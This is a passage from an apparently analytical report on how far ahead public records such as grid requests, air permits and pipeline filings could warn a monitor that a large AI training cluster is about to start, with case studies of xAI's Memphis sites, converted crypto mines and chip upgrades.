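Stopping a data center is expensive. Rhodes and Weber cite a study in which some Texas customers put the cost of losing power as high as $667,000 per megawatt-hour, more than 130 times the state's cap on wholesale prices. But they add that AI companies, given the rate at which they are investing, may think waiting costs even more.

Occasional power cuts would barely slow a training run, which can resume from saved progress. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 operations between interruptions. If the grid operator shut the site off 5% of the time, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 122 days instead of 116.

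SPP's newest proposal, price adaptive service, would interrupt customers far more often. It would cut a site's grid power to zero whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour, according to Holland & Knight. Rhodes and Weber say wholesale prices are often in the tens of dollars, so a cluster on this service could spend much of its time switched off. SPP would also offer it only where the grid needs no upgrades, so it wouldn't help a developer avoid a long construction wait.

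California's grid operator has proposed an interim flexible connection that would provide earlier service, but it leaves the local utilities in charge, according to Holland & Knight. At Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in northern California, Rule 30 makes customers who connect at transmission voltage pay for upgrades up front. The utility can then start without first financing the work itself, but the transformers take just as long to arrive. Dominion's customers also pay deposits on equipment, and its building stage still takes three years.

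### No connection times yet

Most of these procedures are too new for anyone to have received power through them. PJM's services can't start before March 2027, and ERCOT won't allocate power to the Batch Zero projects until spring. The governor's audit also halted ERCOT's approvals in August.

SPP is the exception. A customer who signed a study agreement when the rules took effect on January 15, 2026, could have had the study results by mid-April, and conditional service became available in June. SPP promoted both in a June blog post but did not name a site that had connected under them. A site that needs a new substation would probably still be under construction.

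The savings in the table are only promises until SPP or another operator publishes actual dates. SPP's blog post describes the 90-day study as being for large loads paired with new or planned generation. But FERC's order sets separate 90-day deadlines for the load and its power plant, and the load deadline applies to any large load that meets the definition.

### What the new rules disclose

Some of the same reforms would make the records easier to read. The most useful could be PJM's large load registry. In the June 2026 version, PJM (2026) proposed to post on its website each large load's description and location, and the company buying transmission service for it. Existing sites would have had to register by March 1, 2027, and new ones before they entered service.

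This would be the first public list of large loads across PJM's region, but it would give little warning because a developer could register a site just before starting it up. The company named would typically be the local utility or electricity supplier, so a monitor would still have to find out who owns the data center. The list would be more useful for checking declarations. If satellite images showed a large data center that wasn't on it, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

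PJM's November filing also includes the registry, which records how much service each existing site has so that PJM can study any increase. Holland & Knight's summary does not mention whether the registry would still be public. If it were, a monitor could learn about a cluster in an existing data center when the data center's owner asked for more power.

Other operators would publish more about the upgrades. MISO proposes a public dashboard, New York's operator would post summaries of the upgrades each project needs, and SPP would make its transmission expansion plan searchable. These disclosures are mainly meant to show who should pay for the upgrades, but they would also show where large customers are connecting. They would appear only after a study and might not name the customer.

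A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. According to Rhodes and Weber, customers must also tell ERCOT about their backup generators. An inspectorate with access to these disclosures could match duplicate requests that outsiders can't. But the rule covers only requests within Texas, so a developer considering one site in Texas and another in Ohio would not have to disclose the Ohio request.

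PJM now requires its utilities to use a standard request format when they ask it to add large customers to its demand forecast, though outsiders still see only the totals. In its 2025 annual report, PJM's *Planning* says the aim is to avoid double-counting and to judge how likely each load is to appear, and when.

Stricter entry rules should also reduce false alarms by removing some projects that nobody will build. PJM would ask for proof of readiness earlier, and ERCOT requires security and site control before it settles its plan. SPP's fees look too small to have much effect. Ten applications would cost a developer $1.1 million up front, about a thousandth of the construction cost of one 100 MW building, and SPP refunds whatever it doesn't spend on the studies.

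SPP requires large loads to have equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect them remotely, and Texas requires utilities to have a way to curtail certain new large customers in an emergency. If a government found an undeclared cluster, it could use this equipment to stop a run, unless the site had enough generators of its own to keep going.

### Sites that fall outside the rules

FERC's June orders apply only to sites connected above 69 kilovolts, and a site just below their 50 MW threshold can still run about 33,000 H100s. SPP's threshold is lower for sites on lower-voltage lines, at 10 MW, or about 6,500 H100s. A 40 MW site connected at 138 kilovolts would be below SPP's threshold, even though it could run four times as many chips as a 10 MW site on a lower-voltage line, which has to register.

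A developer could also divide a cluster among several neighboring connections. New York's grid operator addresses this in its proposed definition by adding up the demand of sites that are within two miles of each other and close together on the grid, so two neighboring 30 MW buildings would count as one 60 MW load. PJM's June proposal applied its 50 MW limit at each delivery point, which would have allowed this kind of split. Its November version applies the limit to a single location.

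FERC's orders don't apply in much of the Southeast and Northwest or in parts of the Southwest, where utilities run their own transmission systems. FERC has encouraged but not required those utilities to adopt similar reforms.

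## What happens when a developer brings its own power?

xAI started training on its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in July 2024, nine or ten months before the grid could supply the site in full. It made up the difference with gas generators parked outside. A developer that does this no longer has to wait for its grid connection, so a monitor who relies on the grid request may get no warning at all.

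The industry calls on-site generation "behind-the-meter" power because the generators stand on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Many developers have since announced similar plants, but few are running yet.

### Two timelines in Memphis

xAI put the cluster in a former Electrolux factory. The two build times usually quoted for it are 122 days for the whole project and 19 days from the first rack to the start of training. Both come from NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network.

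The factory's existing grid connection could supply only 8 MW when the site opened in July 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), upgraded the substation to 50 MW over the summer. The same article cites an estimate that 100,000 H100s need 155 MW.

xAI asked for 150 MW, which needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that supplies MLGW. TVA's chief executive told reporters that it had an obligation to serve the load but could set conditions, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). One of them was that xAI cut its draw at times of peak demand. The board approved the request on November 7, 2024.

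In January 2025, MLGW had not yet delivered the first 150 MW to the site. Fortune (2025) reported that the utility had to schedule construction of a new substation, paid for by xAI, to supply it, and that a request for another 150 MW was under review. The new substation began supplying the site on May 1, 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

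| Date | The cluster | The power supply | H100s that grid power alone could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | work begins in the old factory | 8 MW from the existing substation | 5,200 |
| June 2024 | xAI announces the site | first mobile gas generators arrive | 5,200 |
| July 2024 | training starts | still 8 MW from the grid | 5,200 |
| Early September 2024 | 100,000 H100s online | 50 MW after the summer upgrade | 33,000 |
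| November 7, 2024 | training continues | TVA approves 150 MW | 33,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 chips installed | new substation not yet connected | 33,000 |
| May 1, 2025 | first phase fully operational | new substation delivers 150 MW | 98,000 |

The full grid supply arrived nine to ten months after training began and eight months after all 100,000 chips were online. TVA's approval, the most prominent public record of the grid request, came three to four months after training began.

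Generators covered the gap. The first ones date from June 2024, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by the energy data company Cleanview. Early reports described 14 generators of 2.5 MW each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (2025). Their combined 35 MW, plus 8 MW from the grid, could run about 28,000 H100s, which is consistent with the 25,000 that Epoch lists for August 11. Residents later counted more than 35 turbines.

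Thomas argues that the same data center in Virginia would have had to wait until 2031 for a grid connection. That date assumes a seven-year wait, the longest Dominion gave for its biggest customers. In Memphis, the full grid connection took about 11 months from the announcement, so the generators saved xAI less than a year.

The generators mattered even less for a small training run. The 8 MW already at the site could run enough H100s to pass 10^24 operations in a little over two days. The generators did make it possible to train on all 100,000 chips.

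### When did the 122 days start?

NVIDIA gives no start or end date for the 122 days, and other sources imply different ones. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, posted on September 2, 2024 that his team had brought the cluster online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", which would put the start around the beginning of May. But *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that xAI chose the site only in June, about three months before the cluster came online.

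If the 122 days ended when training began in July, work must have started in March. Epoch's date for the first work on the factory, late April, is closer to Musk's count. Both figures can be right if the 19 days ended when the first part of the cluster began training in July and the 122 days ended when all 100,000 chips were online.

Infrastructure Research's newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything* puts the start much earlier. It claims that a company called Phoenix LLC bought the factory in December 2023 and that xAI had been building for six months when it announced the project. It also claims that the new substation was complete by August 2024, which contradicts both Fortune and the Chamber, so its other dates need confirmation. If the purchase date is right, the earliest public trace of Colossus was the sale to Phoenix LLC, an unfamiliar name.

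### How generators and batteries fill the gap

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. A turbine burns it to spin a shaft, as a jet engine does, and a reciprocating engine burns it in cylinders, as a car engine does. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

Aeroderivative turbines are aircraft engines adapted to make electricity, and industrial turbines are simpler machines designed for the ground. In December 2025, Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimated the wait for each type in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry.

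| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented truck-mounted turbines and engines | a few MW to 35 MW | short, if any are available | weeks |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months, under 12 if used | weeks for the smaller ones |
| High-speed engines | 3–7 MW | 15–24 months | weeks for truck-mounted ones |
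| Medium-speed engines | 7–20 MW | 15–24 months | up to 10 months |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | no estimate | weeks |
| Heavy-duty turbines | over 250 MW | 2028 or later | about 2 years |

Installing a small generator takes weeks, but getting one from the factory takes a year or more. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI avoided the factory wait by renting 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and using 34 truck-mounted engine systems from VoltaGrid. Renting works only while rental companies have machines to spare.

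**Batteries** keep the generators stable. Thousands of chips working in step make a cluster's power draw jump up and down. At Colossus 1 it swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). Swings like these wear out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla Megapack batteries to absorb them. The batteries typically store two to four hours of power, so they can also power the site through a short outage.

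An off-grid plant also needs spare machines. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a 200 MW data center has nine 30 MW turbines, or 270 MW in total. Seven run, one stands by in case another fails, and one is free for maintenance. A cluster used only for training can operate with fewer spares, since a short outage barely slows a training run.

### Why turbine backlogs limit the method

The turbine figures in the table are probably too low by now. Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that manufacturers had sold out and that the first open slots were after 2030. Utilities want the same turbines, and only four Western companies make most of the blades, which have to survive extreme heat. Some buyers now pay for another customer's place in line. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included.

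Developers have responded by ordering engines, which need fewer rare metals and attract less competition from utilities. Engine capacity planned for US data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, according to Global Energy Monitor's figures in Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026). But a large on-site plant still needs transformers and switchgear, the same kinds of equipment that slow down utilities.

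The backlog limits how many gigawatts developers can add each year, but it does much less to stop one developer from powering one cluster. A single 16 MW truck-mounted turbine could run about 10,000 H100s, with no spare. General Electric has shipped more than 350 of its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines worldwide, according to Thomas, and each could run nearly 23,000 H100s. A government that already owned a few could move them to a secret site without ordering more.

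### How common is on-site power in 2026?

By mid-2026 Thomas had identified 59 US data centers whose developers planned to generate their own power. They totaled about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Only about 2 GW was running, spread across four projects, and xAI's two Memphis-area sites made up three-quarters of that. About 60% of the 90 GW existed only as announcements or early plans.

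*Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, putting each at around 4 GW. One of the largest running plants, at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, had started up with almost no media attention. Cleanview showed it in a satellite image.

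Announcements are a poor guide to actual construction, as they are in the grid queues. Fermi America describes its Texas project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The company could not raise the money because it had no tenant.

Forecasts of how many new US data centers will use on-site power differ widely. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) cites an estimate by the energy data company Enverus that on-site power will serve 22.5 GW of the data centers built between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of the total added. SemiAnalysis expects it to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Both companies sell data to the industry, and their forecasts depend on how many of the planned plants developers finish. Even the lower forecast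 would make on-site power a common way to supply an AI cluster.

There is less evidence from other countries. BloombergNEF found that almost 90% of the planned projects worldwide were in the US, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center, is in Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border. Its power plant is across the border in Southaven, so a search of only Tennessee's records would have missed it. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW by July 2026. Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than double the number the company had acknowledged.

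**Stargate Abilene.** This Texas campus appears to have started on grid power and added on-site gas later, although Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* states that it would do the reverse. Epoch estimates that the first building was running in September 2025, and the older substation was big enough for two buildings. Thomas reports that Crusoe finished the site's ten gas turbines, with a capacity of 360 MW, in January 2026. The campus could have started on gas only if Crusoe ran some of the turbines before finishing them all.

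**Stargate Shackelford** is off-grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each for a campus with 1.4 GW of computing equipment. In September 2026 they expected it to start "imminently", but Epoch expects the first building to be running in August 2027. Thomas saw no generators in satellite images from the first half of 2026.

### Do these sites still file grid requests?

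Many developers that start with their own power later connect to the grid, because grid power is usually cheaper and the generators can then serve as backup. Thomas calls this the most striking pattern in his data, though he doesn't count how many sites follow it. Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 and plans to connect to the grid eventually. Its utility had told it to expect a wait of many years. In El Paso, a 366 MW plant will power a Meta data center off-grid for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek approval to connect it.

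When a site has its own power, a grid request still reveals its location, but the requested date no longer shows when training could start. A monitor who saw a request for power in 2031 might schedule the site last for inspection, even though it was already running.

The megawatts in a grid request can also understate a cluster's size. Holbrook and colleagues give an illustrative data center that needs 1,000 MW, has 1,200 MW of its own generation, and requests only 250 MW from the grid. A monitor who estimated the cluster's size from that request would get a quarter of the true figure. Texas has rules for this arrangement, which lets a large customer reserve less transmission capacity.

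Fully off-grid sites have no reason to file a grid connection request. Besides Shackelford, Thomas lists the Joule campus in Utah, where the developer plans to generate all its power on site with no utility connection.

### Which records replace the grid request?

An on-site plant usually leaves records with an air regulator and a pipeline company, and sometimes with the grid operator. The table gives examples of how far ahead these records appear. The Amazon dates come from AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), those for Colossus 2's first cluster from Epoch, and the rest from Holbrook and colleagues.

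| Record | Example | Record dated | Later or earlier event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Amazon's 7.5 GW plant, Texas | January 2026 | construction permits, August 2026 | 7 months before |
| Air permit | Colossus 2's plant, Mississippi | March 2026 | first large cluster running, October 2025 | 5 months after |
| Air permit application | 560 MW fuel-cell plant, Texas | December 19, 2025 | approval, January 14, 2026 | 26 days before |
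| Pipeline application | line to power plants for a Meta campus, Louisiana | July 2026 | planned first gas, February 2028 | 19 months before |
| State approval for sharing an existing power plant | 760 MW data center, Texas | May 2026 | no start date given | unknown |

Air permits are the most useful of these records. Thomas notes that they often list turbine models and capacities, so a monitor can estimate the cluster's size. Cleanview identified the Amazon plant by matching a permit's location with satellite images of land clearing, then confirmed the link with Amazon.

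How closely regulators review a plant depends on how much it could emit if it ran at full power all year. Under federal rules, a simple gas turbine plant that could emit 250 tons or more of any one regulated pollutant a year needs a major review. By law, the regulator has up to a year to decide after receiving a complete application. Plants that could emit less need a lighter permit, with at least 30 days of public comment. The limits are much lower where the air is already polluted, such as 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in Dallas and Houston.

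With good pollution controls, a large plant can still avoid the major review. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW, enough to power roughly 169,000 H100s. A developer can also avoid the review by promising to run the plant fewer hours.

Some states require even less. In Texas, the 560 MW fuel-cell plant in the table got a standard permit for a $900 fee. According to Thomas, Ohio created a 45-day approval for on-site power plants in 2025, with no public notice or hearing. The state still has a file on such a plant, but a monitor without access to that file may find no record of the plant.

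Under federal rules, portable engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months also don't need ordinary permits. The exemption covers reciprocating engines but not large turbines. Within 12 months, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 operations, and the developer could then remove the engines without ever applying for an ordinary permit.

**Gas connections** take longer to arrange and are harder to avoid for a large plant. The Louisiana pipeline in the table is only 13 miles long and needs no compressor station, yet its developer expects 19 months from application to first gas. It will feed utility plants, so it illustrates pipeline timing rather than on-site power. Pipelines within Texas can be built faster because the developer deals mainly with one state agency. Crusoe filed for its own pipeline at Abilene.

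A gas contract is a better guide to a plant's size than an air permit. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has a contract for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, but its pending air permit would cover 5,230 MW. Holbrook and colleagues think the developer may sign more contracts or may have asked for a large permit as a precaution. A small site can run without a pipeline, since suppliers also deliver compressed gas by truck.

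**Generator registrations** are the weakest substitute for grid connection requests. Texas requires notice to ERCOT and a state review when a data center shares certain power plants that were registered as stand-alone grid suppliers as of September 2025. The rule doesn't cover new off-grid plants. ERCOT would probably learn of new generators if their owner also requested a grid connection, but then a monitor could read the request itself.

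### What happened when permits came late

xAI ran its generators without waiting. At Colossus 1, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines operating without air permits from June 2024, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. The center says xAI removed them only after it gave notice of a lawsuit in June 2025. But the Chamber had already announced in May that half would leave within two months because the grid supply had arrived.

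The state of Mississippi accepted that trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven could run for up to a year without a permit. The civil rights group NAACP sued over the turbines in April 2026. On October 30 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and found that the turbines did not qualify as mobile sources, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet ruled on a request for an injunction.

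If her reading stands, developers in Mississippi will need a permit before they build such a plant, so monitors will see the record sooner. That would help only where the government enforces its own rules, because a government hiding a cluster could exempt the plant from them.

Other developers have had to wait. In November 2025, the developer of Oracle's **Project Jupiter** in New Mexico, another Stargate site, applied for permits for two gas plants, promising to keep each plant's emissions just under the 250-ton threshold. One plant could have emitted 521 tons a year, but the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. The state judged caps so close to the threshold unenforceable, and the developer lowered both to 245 tons. After 7,155 public comments and the prospect of a hearing, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells.

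The new design did not end the delay. In August the state's supreme court paused the air-permit proceeding, and a week later it refused to lift the pause. The pipeline was due in service on August 15 but still had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028.

In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant at a data center for Microsoft. Seven of the nine stages of computing capacity it had promised depended on the plant. Nebius replaced the plant's engines with 328 MW of fuel cells, partly because they are easier to permit. At both sites, the power plant became the slow part of the project, and disputes over it produced public records long before any chips could run.

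## Can a cluster go into a building that already has power?

Yes. US cryptocurrency mines alone have grid connections for more than 10 GW, and two companies that set out to convert mines for AI expected the work to take three to nine months. Owners of AI data centers can also replace old accelerators with new ones, and developers can add chips under an approval that a utility granted years earlier. None of these options requires a new connection request.

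### Mines, factories and ordinary data centers

A cryptocurrency mine is a building, or a yard of containers, full of computers that compete to solve puzzles for digital money, usually Bitcoin. Electricity is its main running cost, so miners look for sites with plenty of cheap power. The usual count of US mines comes from *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), in which the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mines but could estimate the maximum draw of only 101. Those 101 total 10,275 MW, or about 102 MW each. Dividing the total by all 137 mines gives 75 MW, which is too low because the total excludes the other 36.

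The count is also old. EIA planned a monthly survey for 2024 but has discontinued it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still relies on the earlier figures. That report notes that EIA had both location and capacity for only 52 of the mines. No exact count exists of the US sites that could be converted to AI, according to *Data center developers are zeroing in on a new target*, published by CARNM, an association of commercial real estate agents in New Mexico.

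The table shows how many H100s some of these sites could run, on the same assumptions as before.

| Site | Earlier use | Power | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 US mines together | mining | 10,275 MW | 6.7 million |
| Each of two mines at Rockdale, Texas | aluminum smelter, then mining | up to 500 MW | 327,000 |
| Bitfarms, all sites | mining | 341 MW | 223,000 |
| Core Scientific, Pecos, Texas | mining | 300 MW | 196,000 |
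| Lordstown, Ohio | factory | up to 300 MW | 196,000 |
| Hyperscale Data, Michigan | mining | 20 MW | 13,000 |

Scher and colleagues proposed inspecting every aluminum smelter in case one hid an AI cluster. Inspectors would probably need to check closed smelters too, since the bitcoin mines in Rockdale, Texas, are on the site of one.

Bitcoin miners have a strong reason to convert their sites to AI computing, because the price of a bitcoin fell from about $124,000 in October 2025 to about $70,000 in early 2026, below the cost of mining one, according to CARNM. Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) describes an earlier stage of the shift. CoreWeave, a former miner that rents out AI computing, had been leasing a growing share of Core Scientific's capacity and announced a plan to buy the company in July 2025.

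The smallest site in the table has the clearest timetable. A company that rents out AI chips leased 20 MW of Hyperscale Data's cryptocurrency mine in Michigan in June 2026 (Oladimeji, 2026, *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center*). Mining stopped on September 1, and Hyperscale Data expected the AI capacity to be running in the last quarter of the year, three to seven months after the lease. At the speed assumed earlier, 13,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about 21 hours.

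The mining company HIVE planned to convert its bitcoin mine at Boden, Sweden, in about nine months from the start of construction to the first revenue, according to *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* on the investor site Value the Markets. Both timetables are company plans, and companies tend to give investors short ones. But they are close to the four and eight months that Epoch recorded for xAI's two Memphis sites, which also started in existing buildings.

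Bitfarms has not given a date but makes the same argument about time. It told investors that its 341 MW of live connections let it start without long negotiations with power suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Is AI more appealing than crypto now?*

The Pecos project reuses the site's power but not its buildings. Core Scientific plans to move 300 MW from mining to AI and eventually expand the campus to 1.5 GW, according to crypto.news' *Core Scientific shifts Bitcoin mining site toward 1.5GW AI data center plan*. The first hall is new, and CMC Crypto News' *Core Scientific Converts Bitcoin Mine Into 1.5GW AI Hub* reports that the company is targeting early 2027 for it. A monitor could therefore follow its construction in satellite images, as at an undeveloped site.

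Developers can also save time by putting a cluster in a factory that already has power, as xAI did with its first Colossus cluster. SoftBank and Foxconn run a plant in Lordstown that makes AI servers, and Epoch AI expects the data center there to use the grid because the plant already has a substation. The town has since banned further data centers.

Ordinary data centers are the most numerous candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese ones.

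### What has to change inside

Converting a Bitcoin mine into an AI cluster means replacing almost everything except the power supply. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine, so the developer has to bring in accelerators. The machines in a mine also work independently, so the mine doesn't need the fast network that training requires.

Cooling is probably the hardest part. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from a server maker, puts the power draw of a rack of 72 Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, compared with about 41 kilowatts for a rack of four H100 servers. Air can cool the H100 rack, but the Rubin rack needs liquid piped directly to the chips, and so does the smaller eight-chip Rubin server. Most older halls don't have these pipes. A developer in a hurry could avoid installing them by using older chips, but would get less computing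 power per megawatt.

The floor also has to hold the racks. A full liquid-cooled rack weighs more than a tonne, which a factory's concrete slab can usually bear but the raised floor of an older data center may not.

Reliability is less of an obstacle for training than for other uses. Cryptocurrency mines often shut down when electricity is expensive, so they have little need for backup generators, while a company serving chatbot users has to keep its service running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power draw.

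### New chips on the same connection

A data center that already holds accelerators can gain computing power without drawing more electricity by replacing them with newer ones. If chips improve by a factor of 1.6 each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, chips three years newer would give a 100 MW site full of H100s about four times as much computing power.

That rate looks too high for recent chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a gain of 40% a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly that figure in late 2026. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post relaying figures from SemiAnalysis, reports a 47% gain from the H100's generation to Blackwell and an 83% gain from Blackwell to Rubin. Together, these amount to a 2.7-fold improvement in about four years, or 28% a year.

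| Yearly improvement | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Scher and Thiergart) | 65,000 | 105,000 | 167,000 | 268,000 |
| 1.4 (Epoch AI) | 65,000 | 92,000 | 128,000 | 179,000 |
| 1.28 (gu-log, from SemiAnalysis) | 65,000 | 84,000 | 107,000 | 137,000 |

*Computing power of a 100 MW site, in H100-equivalents.*

The lowest rate seems to compare chips alone, while a site also has to power the servers around them. In an H100 server, the chips use only 55% of the electricity. A comparison of whole systems gives a better estimate:

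- NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 1,260 × 10^15 operations a second for a Rubin rack, in the 8-bit number format common in training. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that equals about 637 H100s.
- With 20% added for the rest of the site, each rack needs 228 to 276 kilowatts, so 100 MW can run 362 to 438 racks.
- The site then has the computing power of 231,000 to 279,000 H100s, or 3.5 to 4.3 times as much as before.

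Over the four years between the two generations, that averages a factor of 1.37 to 1.44 a year, close to Epoch's rate. Replacing three-year-old chips should therefore give about 2.7 times as much computation for the same power. A run of 10^27 operations on 100 MW would then take about 65 days instead of 177.

NVIDIA is more optimistic about its own product, describing a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips and 700 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to about 354,000 H100s. At 2CRSi's figures, the racks for that many chips would draw 106 to 128 MW before cooling, so NVIDIA presumably runs them below full power. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 50 times more output per megawatt from Blackwell than from the H100's generation, but that figure is for running a finished model, not training one.

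Real sites have a mix of old and new chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a Nebraska data center at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW two years later. Computing power per megawatt grows 2.7 times, or about 1.65 times a year, which is faster than any rate in the table. The site still has chips several generations old, so new ones improve its average by more than a single year's progress.

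Replacing the chips would probably take most of a year, based on Epoch's figure of a half-year wait for chips and Oracle's three months of installation at Abilene. The old chips can keep working until the new ones arrive. Neither figure includes time to remove the old racks or install liquid cooling.

Someone monitoring grid records would find almost no sign that a cluster had replaced existing equipment, because the site draws the same 100 MW and keeps its old connection. It also gives off the same heat. This strongly supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips, since the main change is the delivery of new accelerators.

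### Capacity approved but never drawn

Large customers often have permission to use more power than they do. In Texas in June 2026, ERCOT had approved them to use about 5 GW more than it observed them using, enough for 3.2 million H100s. The spare capacity was at most 5 GW, since some of the sites were already installing equipment.

The same happens on a smaller scale during a normal ramp-up. At the planned Bristow substation in Virginia, Dominion expects to deliver 50 MW at first and 213 MW by 2029. The original request also covers the other 163 MW, enough for about 107,000 H100s. A monitor who saw that request would know roughly how large the site could become, but grid records might not show when each batch of chips arrived.

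Some planned mines also have unused approvals. EIA reports that Texas had 41 GW of requests for new mining capacity, of which 9 GW had approved planning studies. Developers can't have built all 9 GW, because all the large loads running in Texas by April 2026 came to only 5.9 GW. A company could buy an approved but unbuilt project and try to use its place on the grid for an AI cluster. ERCOT might require a new study, since different equipment reacts differently to a dip in voltage, and the buyer would then lose part of the time it hoped to save.

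Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An owner can't simply fill the remaining 20 to 40% with more chips, because the site needs that capacity when all the equipment runs at once.

### What still shows from outside

The utility can see changes in a site's load, but the public usually cannot. EIA notes that many miners cut back or shut down when power is expensive, and that ERCOT had enlisted up to 1,530 MW of large customers, many of them miners, to reduce their power use at peak times. If a mine stops doing this after several years, its owner may have switched to AI or may only have signed a different electricity contract. An operator hiding a cluster could keep cutting back at peaks and lose little training time.

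**New cooling equipment** is easier to see. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together, because the combination distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories. A mine already has a grid connection, so the main change would be new rows of cooling units. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers would stand out more beside a small shed than beside a big factory.

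Some cooling can't be seen from outside. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch once calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Air permits can provide information about a site when the developer adds generators. Data centers normally need one for their diesel backup, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address and the owner. A cluster used only for training could do without backup generators.

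The conversions in Michigan, Texas and Sweden were easy to find because companies announced them to attract investors. Even so, Hyperscale Data did not name the customer that would run the chips.

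## How much warning would a monitor get, and would it be enough?

For a new data center of more than 100 MW in Virginia, a monitor reading public grid records would typically get about 40 months of warning. A faster connection could cut that to about a year and a half. If the developer brings its own turbines, the first grid record may appear after training has started. Installing new chips in a building that already has power may leave no new grid record.

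### The calculation

Separating the installation of the chips from the building work refines the earlier formula:

- start date = later of (power date, building date) + remaining installation time
- warning time = start date − date the record becomes readable

The remaining installation time is how long installation takes after the site has both power and a building. It is close to zero if installers set up the racks while the utility is still finishing the substation. If they wait for power and then install tens of thousands of chips at Oracle's pace at Abilene, it is about three months. A cautious monitor would assume zero, because training can start on part of a cluster.

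### Four cases

In Virginia, the need slide comes a median of 40 months before the expected in-service date, while the fastest builders take only 16 months to build. Power arrives last, and a monitor would get 40 to 43 months of warning.

The warning varies widely by site. Allen Creek's slide came only 26 months before its expected date. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2025) lists an October 8, 2025 need meeting for Sky Lark, a 202 MW data center campus in Prince William County that is expected to enter service on the last day of 2030, almost 63 months later. Most of this spread comes from how soon customers ask for power. The warning also depends on which record a monitor uses. Waiting for the annual plan would lose about 15 months, while access to Dominion's own files would add roughly 5 to 14.

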